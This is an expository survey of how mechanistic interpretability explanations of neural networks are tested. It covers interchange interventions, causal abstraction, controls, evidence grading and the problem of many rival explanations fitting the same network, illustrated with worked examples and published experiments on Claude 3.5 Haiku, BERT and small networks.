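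Researchers disagree about which science interpretability should imitate. Olah's informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares it to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the parameters as the program and the architecture as the machine that runs it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a later paper by his colleagues at Anthropic, treats a trained model somewhat like an organism, in which a simple process has produced intricate mechanisms, and looks for these mechanisms case by case. An article in The Transmitter also compares a pretrained model to an organism such as a mouse or a fruit fly, because it was not built to test a theory and researchers first have to discover what it computes.

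A common criticism of this approach is that the parts it finds may come from the researcher. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that people who simplify a model to explain it can mistake their own abstractions for the model's. The unstable dictionary features show that this is a real risk. But a researcher can invent the name "Texas" and still correctly predict the effect of replacing Texas with California. An abstraction that repeatedly passes such tests describes something about the network, even if the researcher invented it.

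Other researchers hope to find general laws like those in physics. A physicist can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules, and perhaps a few quantities could summarise billions of weights in the same way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a "learning mechanics" that would explain trained networks by the process that produces them, much as evolution explains biology. Such laws could let researchers rule out mechanisms before running an experiment, which they can't yet do for networks.

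Averages discard details that some important behaviours depend on. If one odd sentence can make a model ignore its safety training, a quantity averaged over billions of weights is unlikely to reveal why. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* presents such a theory as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, not a replacement. It predicts that interpretability researchers will discover phenomena for the theory to explain, and that the theory will help them in turn. The two approaches conflict only if someone offers a general law as the explanation of a particular behaviour.

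Dan Hendrycks and a co-author raised a more fundamental objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which followed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praising the attempt to open the black box and understand all its pieces. They argue that networks are complex systems, in which countless weak interactions produce behaviour that no small set of parts explains. Meteorologists do not follow single molecules, and drivers often cannot say why they chose one parking space over another. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so a paragraph is unlikely to capture what they do, and if it could, the model could presumably be much smaller.

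They also point to setbacks in interpretability research. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried another set of sentences. Researchers took months to find the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and these worked less well when the format changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

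The argument from size is the weakest of these, because it concerns an explanation of the whole model. The human genome would fill roughly 750 megabytes, but Mitchell's explanation of ATP synthesis fits in a paragraph because it covers only one function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more general reply. A network that handles new inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and anything with regularities can be described more briefly. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. This is much less certain because, as they observe, a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but not easier to understand. They think mechanistic interpretability needs the conjecture to be true in order to succeed, so the objection remains open until researchers have tried to explain many more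 behaviours.

The record justifies modest expectations, though some of the failures also show that the claims were testable. The claim about the BERT neuron was specific enough for a second dataset to refute it. Hendrycks and his co-author favour representation engineering, a "top-down" method that looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. But "this pattern controls honesty" is also a high-level mechanistic claim, so it needs the same evidence as a claim about a circuit, including evidence that changing the pattern does not affect other behaviour.

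The objection that short explanations leave out rare cases is harder to answer, since these exceptions are often where the risks lie. If an explanation holds for 99 per cent of prompts and a model receives a million prompts a day, the explanation fails for 10,000 of them. Stating the range of an explanation tells its users where they can rely on it, but leaves the behaviour outside that range unexplained.

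## Testing the explanation by intervention

A specific explanation predicts what a network will do when someone changes one of its intermediate values. If a network adds three numbers by first adding two of them, raising that intermediate sum by 5 should raise the answer by 5. Researchers often describe such tests in terms of *causal abstraction*, the relation that holds when interventions on a simple model and the matching interventions on a network give matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the mathematics and uses it to describe many existing methods in one language, including ablation, patching and steering.

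### The procedure

A worked example from the Stanford AI Lab uses a small network that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and returns their sum without error. It has one hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. One hypothesis is that the network adds a and b first and then adds c.

1. Write the explanation as a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, the values that each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from others. Here the inputs are a, b and c, the intermediate variable is S = a + b, and the output is S + c.

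2. Fix the alignment map, the rule that says which part of the network's activity corresponds to which variable. Suppose that L3 corresponds to S.

3. Choose input pairs. Each pair has a base, which the network processes during the test, and a source, which supplies the replacement value. Let the base be (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6).

4. Predict. On the source, S is 9. Putting 9 in place of S on the base gives 9 + 5 = 14, whereas an ordinary run gives 9.

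5. Intervene. Run the network on the source and record L3, then run it on the base with the recorded value in L3. The researcher doesn't need to know how L3 encodes the number 9, because the source run provides the code.

6. Compare. If the network returns 14, the pair is a match.

Write N for the network, H for the causal model, x for the base and y for the source. A match means that

N(x, with L3 set to L3(y)) = H(x, with S set to S(y))

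If this holds for every pair of inputs, S is a causal abstraction of L3. If it holds for every variable in the causal model, the whole model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment map. Explanations rarely match the network on every input pair, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the network and the causal model agree after the same swap.

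An explanation can match a network's output on every input and still fail when tested by intervention. For example, a network can add three numbers a, b and c using two hidden neurons, p = a + b/2 and q = b/2 + c, and the output p + q. A causal model that first adds a and b, then adds c, always gives the same sum. But copying p from the run on (4, 5, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3) makes the network output 6.5 + 4 = 10.5, while the causal model predicts 9 + 3 = 12. The two agree only when b is the same in both inputs. No weighted combination of p and q equals a + b, so intervening on a different direction in the hidden layer would not fix the mismatch.

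### Pairs that separate rival explanations

In a rival account, L3 holds b + c and the network adds a afterwards. Copying L3 from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) doesn't distinguish this account from the original explanation, because both predict 12. Copying it from (5, 5, 6) does, because the original explanation then predicts 13 and the rival still predicts 12.

| Source, with (1, 2, 3) as base | If L3 holds a + b | If L3 holds b + c | If L3 holds a + c |
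|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 | 2 + 11 = 13 |
| (4, 6, 8) | 10 + 3 = 13 | 1 + 14 = 15 | 2 + 12 = 14 |

The pair with (4, 5, 6) can still rule out the explanation that L3 holds the entire sum, which predicts 15, and the explanation that L3 does nothing, which predicts 6.

The accounts with a + b and b + c make the same prediction whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source. If each number is a random digit from 0 to 9, this happens in about 7 per cent of pairs and does little harm. But if every input in the test set is a run of consecutive numbers, such as (1, 2, 3) or (4, 5, 6), it happens in every pair, so no number of pairs can distinguish the accounts. Text contains many such regularities. A researcher should therefore write down the rival account before choosing the pairs, and choose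 pairs for which it predicts a different result.

### Reading the score

An interchange intervention accuracy of 85 per cent can be less convincing than it sounds. Suppose a researcher tests 200 pairs and finds 170 matches, but a rival explanation predicts the same result on 120 of the pairs, and the network matched on all of these.

| Pairs (invented numbers) | Number | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
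| All | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Rival predicts the same result | 120 | 120 | 100% |
| Rival predicts a different result | 80 | 50 | 62.5% |

Only the 80 pairs on which the explanation and its rival make different predictions can help us choose between them, and the explanation is right about 50 of these (62.5 per cent). If the rival is right about the other 30, its overall accuracy is 150 out of 200, or 75 per cent. Both explanations could then be published with respectable scores, although they contradict each other on two fifths of the pairs. If the other 30 results match neither explanation, some third process is probably at work.

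A score also needs to be compared with what chance would produce. If the network is choosing between "is" and "are", a swap that scrambled its preference would match the prediction about half the time. A score of 50 out of 80 is not far above that, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 52 to 73 per cent. The same score would be hard to get by chance if the network were choosing among fifty state capitals.

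The number of pairs needed depends on how close the score is to the required threshold. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) finds that the number needed to certify a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of that gap. If the true match rate is 90 per cent, showing that it exceeds 85 takes at least about 100 pairs, and showing that it exceeds 89 takes about 2,400. The work required also depends on how the claim is worded. Showing that some circuit of a given size is enough for a behaviour takes only one example of such a circuit, but showing that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every smaller one. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 circuits of two heads alone.

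### Variables spread over many neurons

In a large network, a variable usually corresponds to a direction in activation space instead of a neuron. The researcher then replaces only the part of the activation that lies along the direction, an operation that Geiger and colleagues call a distributed interchange intervention. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction,

new activation = base + [(source − base) · u] u

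In an example with two neurons and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), a base activation of (2, 1) has a component of 2 along u, since 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and a source activation of (1, 3) has a component of 3. The intervention adds the difference, 1 unit along u, to the base, which gives (2, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8). This new activation has the source's component along u and the base's component perpendicular to u.

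This flexibility makes it harder to find the right alignment map. A hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, and their activation space has infinitely many directions. The Stanford AI Lab narrows the search with probes and methods that estimate how much each part contributes to the output. Researchers who pick the map that scores best on some pairs have to test it on other pairs. Even then, the search can be too powerful, because a network with random weights can pass if the map is flexible enough.

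Researchers can also train a network to pass interchange tests, for instance to make it apply the same rule to different groups of people. The trained network then has the desired structure, but this is not evidence about how the original network worked.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step account of the Dallas question on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They first built an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. The features came from a replacement model, which uses 30 million features in place of the original model's MLP layers. They kept the original model's attention patterns fixed and added "error nodes" for whatever the features missed. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for the requested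 capital to promote "Austin".

They then inhibited groups of features in the original model by setting each group to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features and the features that promote "Austin", but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital. The model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened the features that promote naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they directly inhibited the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

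Lindsey and colleagues repeated the analysis with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". There would be no reason to expect this result if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

Some of the supporting results are weaker evidence than the swap. The method holds activations before a chosen layer at their perturbed values, so any direct effect on features in those layers automatically agrees with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. The swap itself was not a pure interchange intervention, because they chose the strength of the change instead of copying the values from the Oakland run. Some of their other swaps used places that are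 not American states and needed larger injections, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into the process. Those cases are better evidence of how the model can be steered than of what it does without intervention. The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

The experiment supports a mediating process, since changing the state changed the capital while the city in the prompt stayed the same. It does not show that the state carries the whole effect, and the graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The evidence for coupled stages is good but less complete. The part of the model that produces capitals worked with a state the prompt had not supplied, much as chloroplasts made ATP from a gradient light had not created. But the California features came only from a prompt about Oakland,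 so the swap does not show that this part would work with California features from any other source.

### Planning a rhyme

When asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might write the second line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end, or it might pick the last word first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected the first, but their graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the rhyming sound fed into them.

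They tested this in several ways.

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote towards "habit", and the words leading up to the end of the line changed to suit it.
- They suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only at the line break.
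- They injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

The second experiment is the most informative about location. If the "green" feature made the word "green" more likely wherever it was active, injecting it just before the last word should have worked at least as well as injecting it earlier. The third experiment shows that the effect is not limited to the carrot example, though the sample is small. If the figure covers 50 injections, two per poem, and we treat them as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 56 to 81 per cent.

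The criterion for a match also needs attention. In one example that Lindsey and colleagues print, the line ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit". A plan to mention an animal would explain this better than a plan to use a particular word. In other examples, a line that should rhyme with "light" or "fall" ends in "green". The injections therefore test the step from the planned word to the line, but not the step from the rhyme to the planned word. The evidence for that earlier step comes from the carrot poem, where Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed and replaced the rhyme features.

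The planned word mediates between the first line and the end of the second. The writing stage also worked with a plan from another poem, so it does not need the usual first stage to supply one. It is less clear whether it can run without a plan. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model finished the others too, either by improvising or by using a plan that their tool missed. The claim that "the model sometimes chooses a final word at the line break and writes towards it" fits these results, but "the model plans its rhymes" is too broad.

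### Causal relevance and causal role

If intervening on a component changes a behaviour, this shows that the component is causally relevant to that behaviour. Hu and colleagues distinguish this relevance from the component's causal role, which is the operation it performs. Suppose that ablating a certain attention head lowers the probability of "Austin" on the Dallas prompt. At least three roles would explain this, and each would lead to different results under further interventions.

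| Possible role of the head | After ablation | With its output from the Oakland prompt | With its output from a prompt for the largest city in the state containing Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries the state. | Other state capitals become more likely. | Sacramento | Austin |
| It carries the request for a capital. | Texas or other Texan cities become more likely. | Austin | Houston |
| It supplies a constant signal that later layers need for any answer. | The model does worse on all questions. | Austin | Austin |

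The drop in "Austin" alone does not distinguish between the rows. The kind of mistake the model makes is more informative. In the real experiment, inhibiting one group of features led to wrong capitals, while inhibiting another led to words that were not capitals. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation first, then using it to predict where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. The last point matters because other parts of the model can compensate and so distort the size of any single effect.

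This is one of five principles that they propose, with a preliminary one about measurement:

- Every result depends on how one measured it. The outcome of patching, for instance, can vary with the way the experimenter corrupts the input and with the score.
- The choice of neurons, features or circuits as the unit of explanation is itself a hypothesis.
- Information that is present may go unused. In human vision, researchers can decode the category of an object from many areas, but only some of these predict how people categorise it.
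- Relevance is not role.
- Knowing the role of each component does not reveal how the components depend on one another. That takes interventions on several of them, as in the mice whose two hemispheres could each restore the other.
- Researchers should look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and then reconsider the unit they began with.

Hu and colleagues don't intend these principles as a checklist to complete in order, and a single study may address only some of them. They give no thresholds, so the principles can help a reader spot what is missing from an argument but not decide when the evidence is sufficient.

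### Comparing the intermediate steps

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, and Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this leaves the intermediate steps unchecked. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. They also require an abstraction function, which translates activations into the terms of the explanation, and a concretisation function, which translates those terms back into activations. The explanation must satisfy each of four axioms with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input.

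| Axiom | Two things that must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The network's state after step i, and the state that the explanation reaches by running all its own steps up to i |
| Component equivalence | The network's state after step i, and what the explanation's step i makes of the network's actual state just before |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the explanation supplies everything up to step i |
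| Component replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the explanation supplies step i alone |

The axioms about prefixes are necessary because errors accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and the errors are independent, the chain is wrong on about 40 per cent of inputs. In the worst case it is wrong on 50 per cent. With twenty steps the worst case reaches 100 per cent, so the error rates of the single steps no longer guarantee anything about the whole chain.

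Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs and report a 95 per cent upper confidence bound. With no failures in n tests, this bound is about 3/n.

Palumbo and colleagues' new case is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The formulas have ten clauses and at most five variables, so there are at most 32 ways to assign true and false. According to the explanation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second check the formula against various assignments, and the model answers yes if any of these neurons is active. Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of what makes the neurons active. The more complicated one matched the neurons' states better, with an ε of 0.18 against 0.31. But when each description was substituted for that part of the network, the simpler one changed the output less, with an ε of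 0.003 against 0.013. A test of outputs alone would therefore have favoured the description that matched the neurons less well.

In the other case, they re-examined a well-known explanation by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small transformer that computes a + b modulo 113, the remainder after division by 113. The explanation has three steps:

1. The network turns a and b into sines and cosines at five frequencies.
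2. It combines these by trigonometric identities into the sine and cosine of each frequency times a + b.
3. For every possible answer c, it adds up the cosines of each frequency times a + b − c, and it picks the c with the largest total.

For a = 100 and b = 20, the right answer is c = 7, so a + b − c = 113. Each frequency is a whole number of turns per 113, so all five cosines equal 1 and their total is 5, which is higher than the total for any other answer.

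The explanation satisfied all four axioms with an ε of 0.000335, the value that zero failures in about 8,900 tests would give. But its intermediate values are continuous, so Palumbo and colleagues had to decide when two of them count as equal. For the second step, they treated states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε for the two equivalence axioms rose to 1, the worst possible result. The network's values therefore differ from the explanation's in ways that don't affect the answer. The lenient standard is defensible for a claim about how the network gets its answers, but it weakens the check because comparing downstream effects is close to comparing outputs, which was the original objection to interchange interventions.

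The axioms do not replace interchange interventions, because each axiom test uses a single input and so never puts a representation of California into a prompt about Dallas. Palumbo and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary and their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### Controls and predicted non-effects

An explanation that names a variable also implies that many things should not happen. For example, Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The feature was active when the model completed a journal citation with the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year to 1998. The new last digit matched the new sum, and the decade stayed the same.

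The following controls cover the most common ways in which a swap can succeed for the wrong reason, or fail for one.

| Control | Expected result if the explanation is right | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| A source with the same value of the variable | No change. From (0, 3, 9) into (1, 2, 3), a + b is 3 in both, so the answer stays 6. If L3 held b + c, it would be 13. | The swap carries some other property |
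| A random direction, with a change of the same size | No systematic change | Any disturbance would have done the same |
| The same change at another layer or token | No effect, as with "green" away from the line break | The claimed location is wrong or irrelevant |
| An unrelated task | Performance as before | The component is needed for everything |
| An untrained network of the same design | A score near chance | The alignment map does the work itself |
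| A network with a known, built-in circuit | A high score | The test cannot recognise a correct explanation |

Interpretability researchers rarely discuss the last control, which is to run the tests on a known circuit, although chemists would not trust an instrument without a similar check. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* includes this control. It tests whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. Circuits hard-coded into a model matched these ideals, while circuits discovered in trained transformers matched them to varying degrees. Because the tests can recognise a real circuit, the shortfall of the discovered circuits is evidence about those circuits.

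Each kind of evidence needs its own control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) examined whether language models have causal access to a cue that has swayed their decision. The cue changed the decisions, and three kinds of evidence suggested an internal cause: particular components seemed responsible, copying a component's whole output between runs had an effect, and the cue's identity could be recovered from the activations. In the three main models, all three kinds of evidence failed their controls. In a later extension, one result passed, on one measure in one model, but it is weakened because the interventions being compared were not equally strong. The setting is narrow, but an author who reports only one of these kinds of evidence has not ruled out the alternative explanations that the controls test.

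Another test is to vary the strength of the intervention. If a feature carries the claimed variable, the effect should grow predictably with that strength. Lindsey and colleagues replaced "antonym" features with "synonym" features in English, French and Chinese prompts. In all three languages, the model switched from antonyms to synonyms in the language of the prompt at roughly four times the features' natural strength. This agreement between languages supports a shared mechanism, but the strength needed is well outside the normal range.

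The choice of ablation method can determine whether a circuit passes an intervention test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it takes its activations from a run on a corrupted input. Setting those outside activations to zero or to an average over many prompts may give a different result. *FlyHack* (2026) found a similar dependence in a network whose wiring follows that of a fruit fly's visual system. The size of the effects varied with the intervention used for comparison, and the circuits varied with how they were described and with the trained copy of the network. The paper recommends that every claim specify all three, along with the family of models.

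Predictions are most convincing when researchers cannot adjust them after seeing the results. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data and test it blind on models they have not yet examined. Only then would they intervene on the model, using controls and varying the strength of the intervention, and finally test the explanation on unfamiliar kinds of input.

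### Grading the evidence

There is no agreed standard for deciding when such evidence is enough. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that this is one reason findings go unused in fields such as medicine, where somebody has to certify them. *Verdicts*, on the website Mechanistic Validity, proposes a standard with five grades. The site names no author or institution, and searches have not revealed who runs it, so its gradings deserve only as much trust as the reasons given for them.

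| Verdict | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, at least one measurement and a falsifiable prediction |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the part changes the behaviour more than disrupting a random part of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The part is also enough to reproduce the behaviour, affects other behaviours much less, and does so with other prompts, seeds or ablation methods |
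| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the finding extends to new kinds of prompt or another model size |
| Validated (within scope) | Every component has a known function, a new quantitative prediction has come true, and someone has tested the limits of the stated scope |

Two more verdicts are not on the scale. A claim is "disconfirmed" if a prediction fails or the result is an artefact of the method. It is "underdetermined" if the evidence is about equally likely under two accounts. The 120 pairs on which both explanations predicted the same result would leave both explanations underdetermined, no matter how many pairs matched the prediction.

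Mechanistic Validity bases its grade on the weakest kind of evidence, not the average. This is sensible because a very precise measurement of a swap does not make up for a missing control. Its *Case Study* applies the rule to the circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences about John and Mary with the right name. Although this circuit is among the most studied, *Case Study* rates its causal evidence as only "causally suggestive". One reason is that the circuit's score fell below 0.50 when later researchers filled in the rest of the network with activations from other prompts instead of averages.

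Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places the explanation of modular addition at the top, as an example of full understanding. The rounding experiment suggests a reason to hesitate before agreeing. The explanation passed every test that Palumbo and colleagues set for how the network arrives at its answers, but it failed on practically every input as an account of the exact values inside the second step. A grade therefore means little unless it is clear which of these claims it applies to.

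## When a passed test does not settle the matter

An explanation can pass every test described so far and still have rivals that would have passed them too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always imply different data, so that enough data would single out the true values. The model of the gene that acted through two pathways was not identifiable, because the data fixed the sum a + b but not a or b individually. For explanations, *identifiability* means that only one explanation is consistent with the available evidence and the stated assumptions.

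### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations of networks small enough that they could list the candidates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation of this network has to specify which simpler logic gates it combines and which neurons compute them. More than one explanation is possible because XOR can be built as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

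They searched in two directions. They started from the network by enumerating its circuits and running each one with everything else removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 45,543 in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit. For the other direction, they started from two of the 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could implement, and searched for neurons that could stand for the intermediate gates. They required perfect interchange intervention accuracy and still found 159 matches, with some for each formula.

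A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how one neuron can be interpreted in two ways. For inputs A and B, let the hidden neurons be p = A + B and q = max(0, A + B − 0.5), and let the output be 3p − 4q.

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

p can be read as an OR gate if it counts as "on" at 1 or above, or as an AND gate if it counts as on only at 2. The same is true of q. Two readings therefore fit every ordinary run: either p is the OR gate and q the AND gate, with the output on when p is on and q is off, or p and q swap roles.

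An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings of p. We copy p from a run in which both inputs are 0 into a run in which one input is 1. If p is the OR gate, the swap turns it off, and the output should fall to 0. If p is the AND gate, it was off in both runs, and the output should stay at 1. The network returns 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which is closer to 0 than to 1, so p is the OR gate. Many of the 45,543 readings might also fail an interchange test, because they only had to fit ordinary runs. The 159 matches are stronger evidence of a problem, since they had already passed interchange tests.

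When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they examined only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

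These results don't show that there are as many explanations of how a language model names a capital. Apart from noise, XOR has only four inputs, so there are only 12 possible swaps from one input to a different one. The result of each swap is either 0 or 1, which an explanation can match by accident much more easily than one capital out of fifty. Consistent with this, networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in large models, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask those who expect it to disappear to show why.

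Preferring the sparsest explanation didn't single out one candidate in their experiments either, and they doubt that a single extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different account. They would prefer stricter criteria that require an explanation to account for all states of the network and give causal grounds for any component it leaves out.

### An alignment map that does the work

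Researchers usually look for a variable along a direction in activation space, so their alignment map is linear. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, and a nonlinear one can supply structure that the network lacks. Suppose a network has memorised the answers for four cities, and two of its neurons hold an arbitrary code for each city.

| City | Neurons | Relabelled as (state, remainder) | Answer |
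|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Austin |
| Houston | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Austin |
| Oakland | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Sacramento |
| Fresno | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Sacramento |

The relabelling sets the state to 0 if the two neurons agree and to 1 if they differ, and it keeps the second neuron's value as the remainder. Putting Oakland's state into the run on Houston changes the label from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which translates back into Fresno's code, so the network answers "Sacramento". Every other swap also gives the result the two-step account predicts, although the network only looks up four codes. The sorting of cities by state comes from the relabelling. A linear map could not have sorted them, because no single direction gives both Texan cities one value and both Californian cities another.

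If the later layers did compare the two neurons, the network would represent the state, but nonlinearly. The swaps would give the same results whether or not the layers made this comparison, so a researcher cannot use them to distinguish the two cases.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, one can match almost any network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes that different inputs lead to different activations, so that no information is lost, and that some activation exists for every possible output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the conditions more loosely: the network has to solve the task, be large enough for the algorithm to fit, and have roughly reversible layers.

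Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. With flexible maps, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Both results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

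In a further experiment, small networks had to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Earlier work with linear maps had suggested that the algorithm was easier to find in the first layer than in later ones. This difference disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful maps, so the claim about location had depended on the choice of map. They did find one sign of what training contributes, in that simpler maps became enough for a perfect score as a language model learned.

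They conclude that linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, that unrestricted maps make the test uninformative, and that there is no principled rule for how much freedom to allow.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when they argued that on a naive definition almost any physical object carries out any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept the new version of the argument. They would say that a network implements an algorithm even if only a contrived map reveals it, because an experimenter can still use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what happens with inputs that nobody used to find the map. For instance, a child who compares pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by a general method should also succeed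 when arrows replace the faces.

The memorised cities illustrate this reply. A map fitted to four arbitrary codes does not predict how the network will encode El Paso. If the network has a general representation of the state, the same map should work for El Paso without adjustment. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as prices in another currency. They also knew of no pretrained large language model with a demonstrably non-linear causal variable, although small recurrent networks have some. This supports starting with linear maps, but it is weak evidence that non-linear variables are absent, because most researchers search only for linear variables.

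### Structure in untrained networks

When a search tests 1,024 attention heads without correcting for their number, some will pass by luck. The same problem arose in 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, and found some that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

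*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable result for BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomized. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

The comparison with the fish isn't exact, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with praise. The probe has therefore found real information, but that information was already in the input, and the network did not learn to extract it.

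The remedy they propose is to apply the same method to many networks with the same design and random weights, and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

One study compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 20 random networks. When the probes predicted the sentiment of reviews, every BERT layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. When they predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks, and their advantage shrank considerably under this comparison. The test therefore rules out many findings but leaves some in place.

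With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If a single random network does as well as the trained one, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, so the test fails. The sentiment result shows that the probe is poor evidence, but it doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, especially since the gap between BERT and the random networks was growing in the later layers.

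Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. When Méloux and colleagues looked for geographical coordinates in a small Pythia model, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings of place names already contained some geographical information, which the researchers would have attributed to the layers if they had used a fully random network as the baseline. Even against the stricter baseline they chose, the trained model's final layers encoded location significantly better.

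The same control, a comparison with random networks, also applies to interchange interventions, where it shows whether a successful result came from the alignment map rather than the trained network. Méloux and colleagues themselves call this comparison a very low bar. A trained network can pass it easily and still have many incompatible explanations.

### Inputs that always go together

A false explanation can also pass when the map is simple and the network is trained, if the test inputs vary too little. The forum post *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic* describes a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The model copies x₁ to an intermediate h and copies h to the output, so x₂ has no effect. If the two inputs are always equal, the false explanation that the model copies x₂ to h and h to the output can pass.

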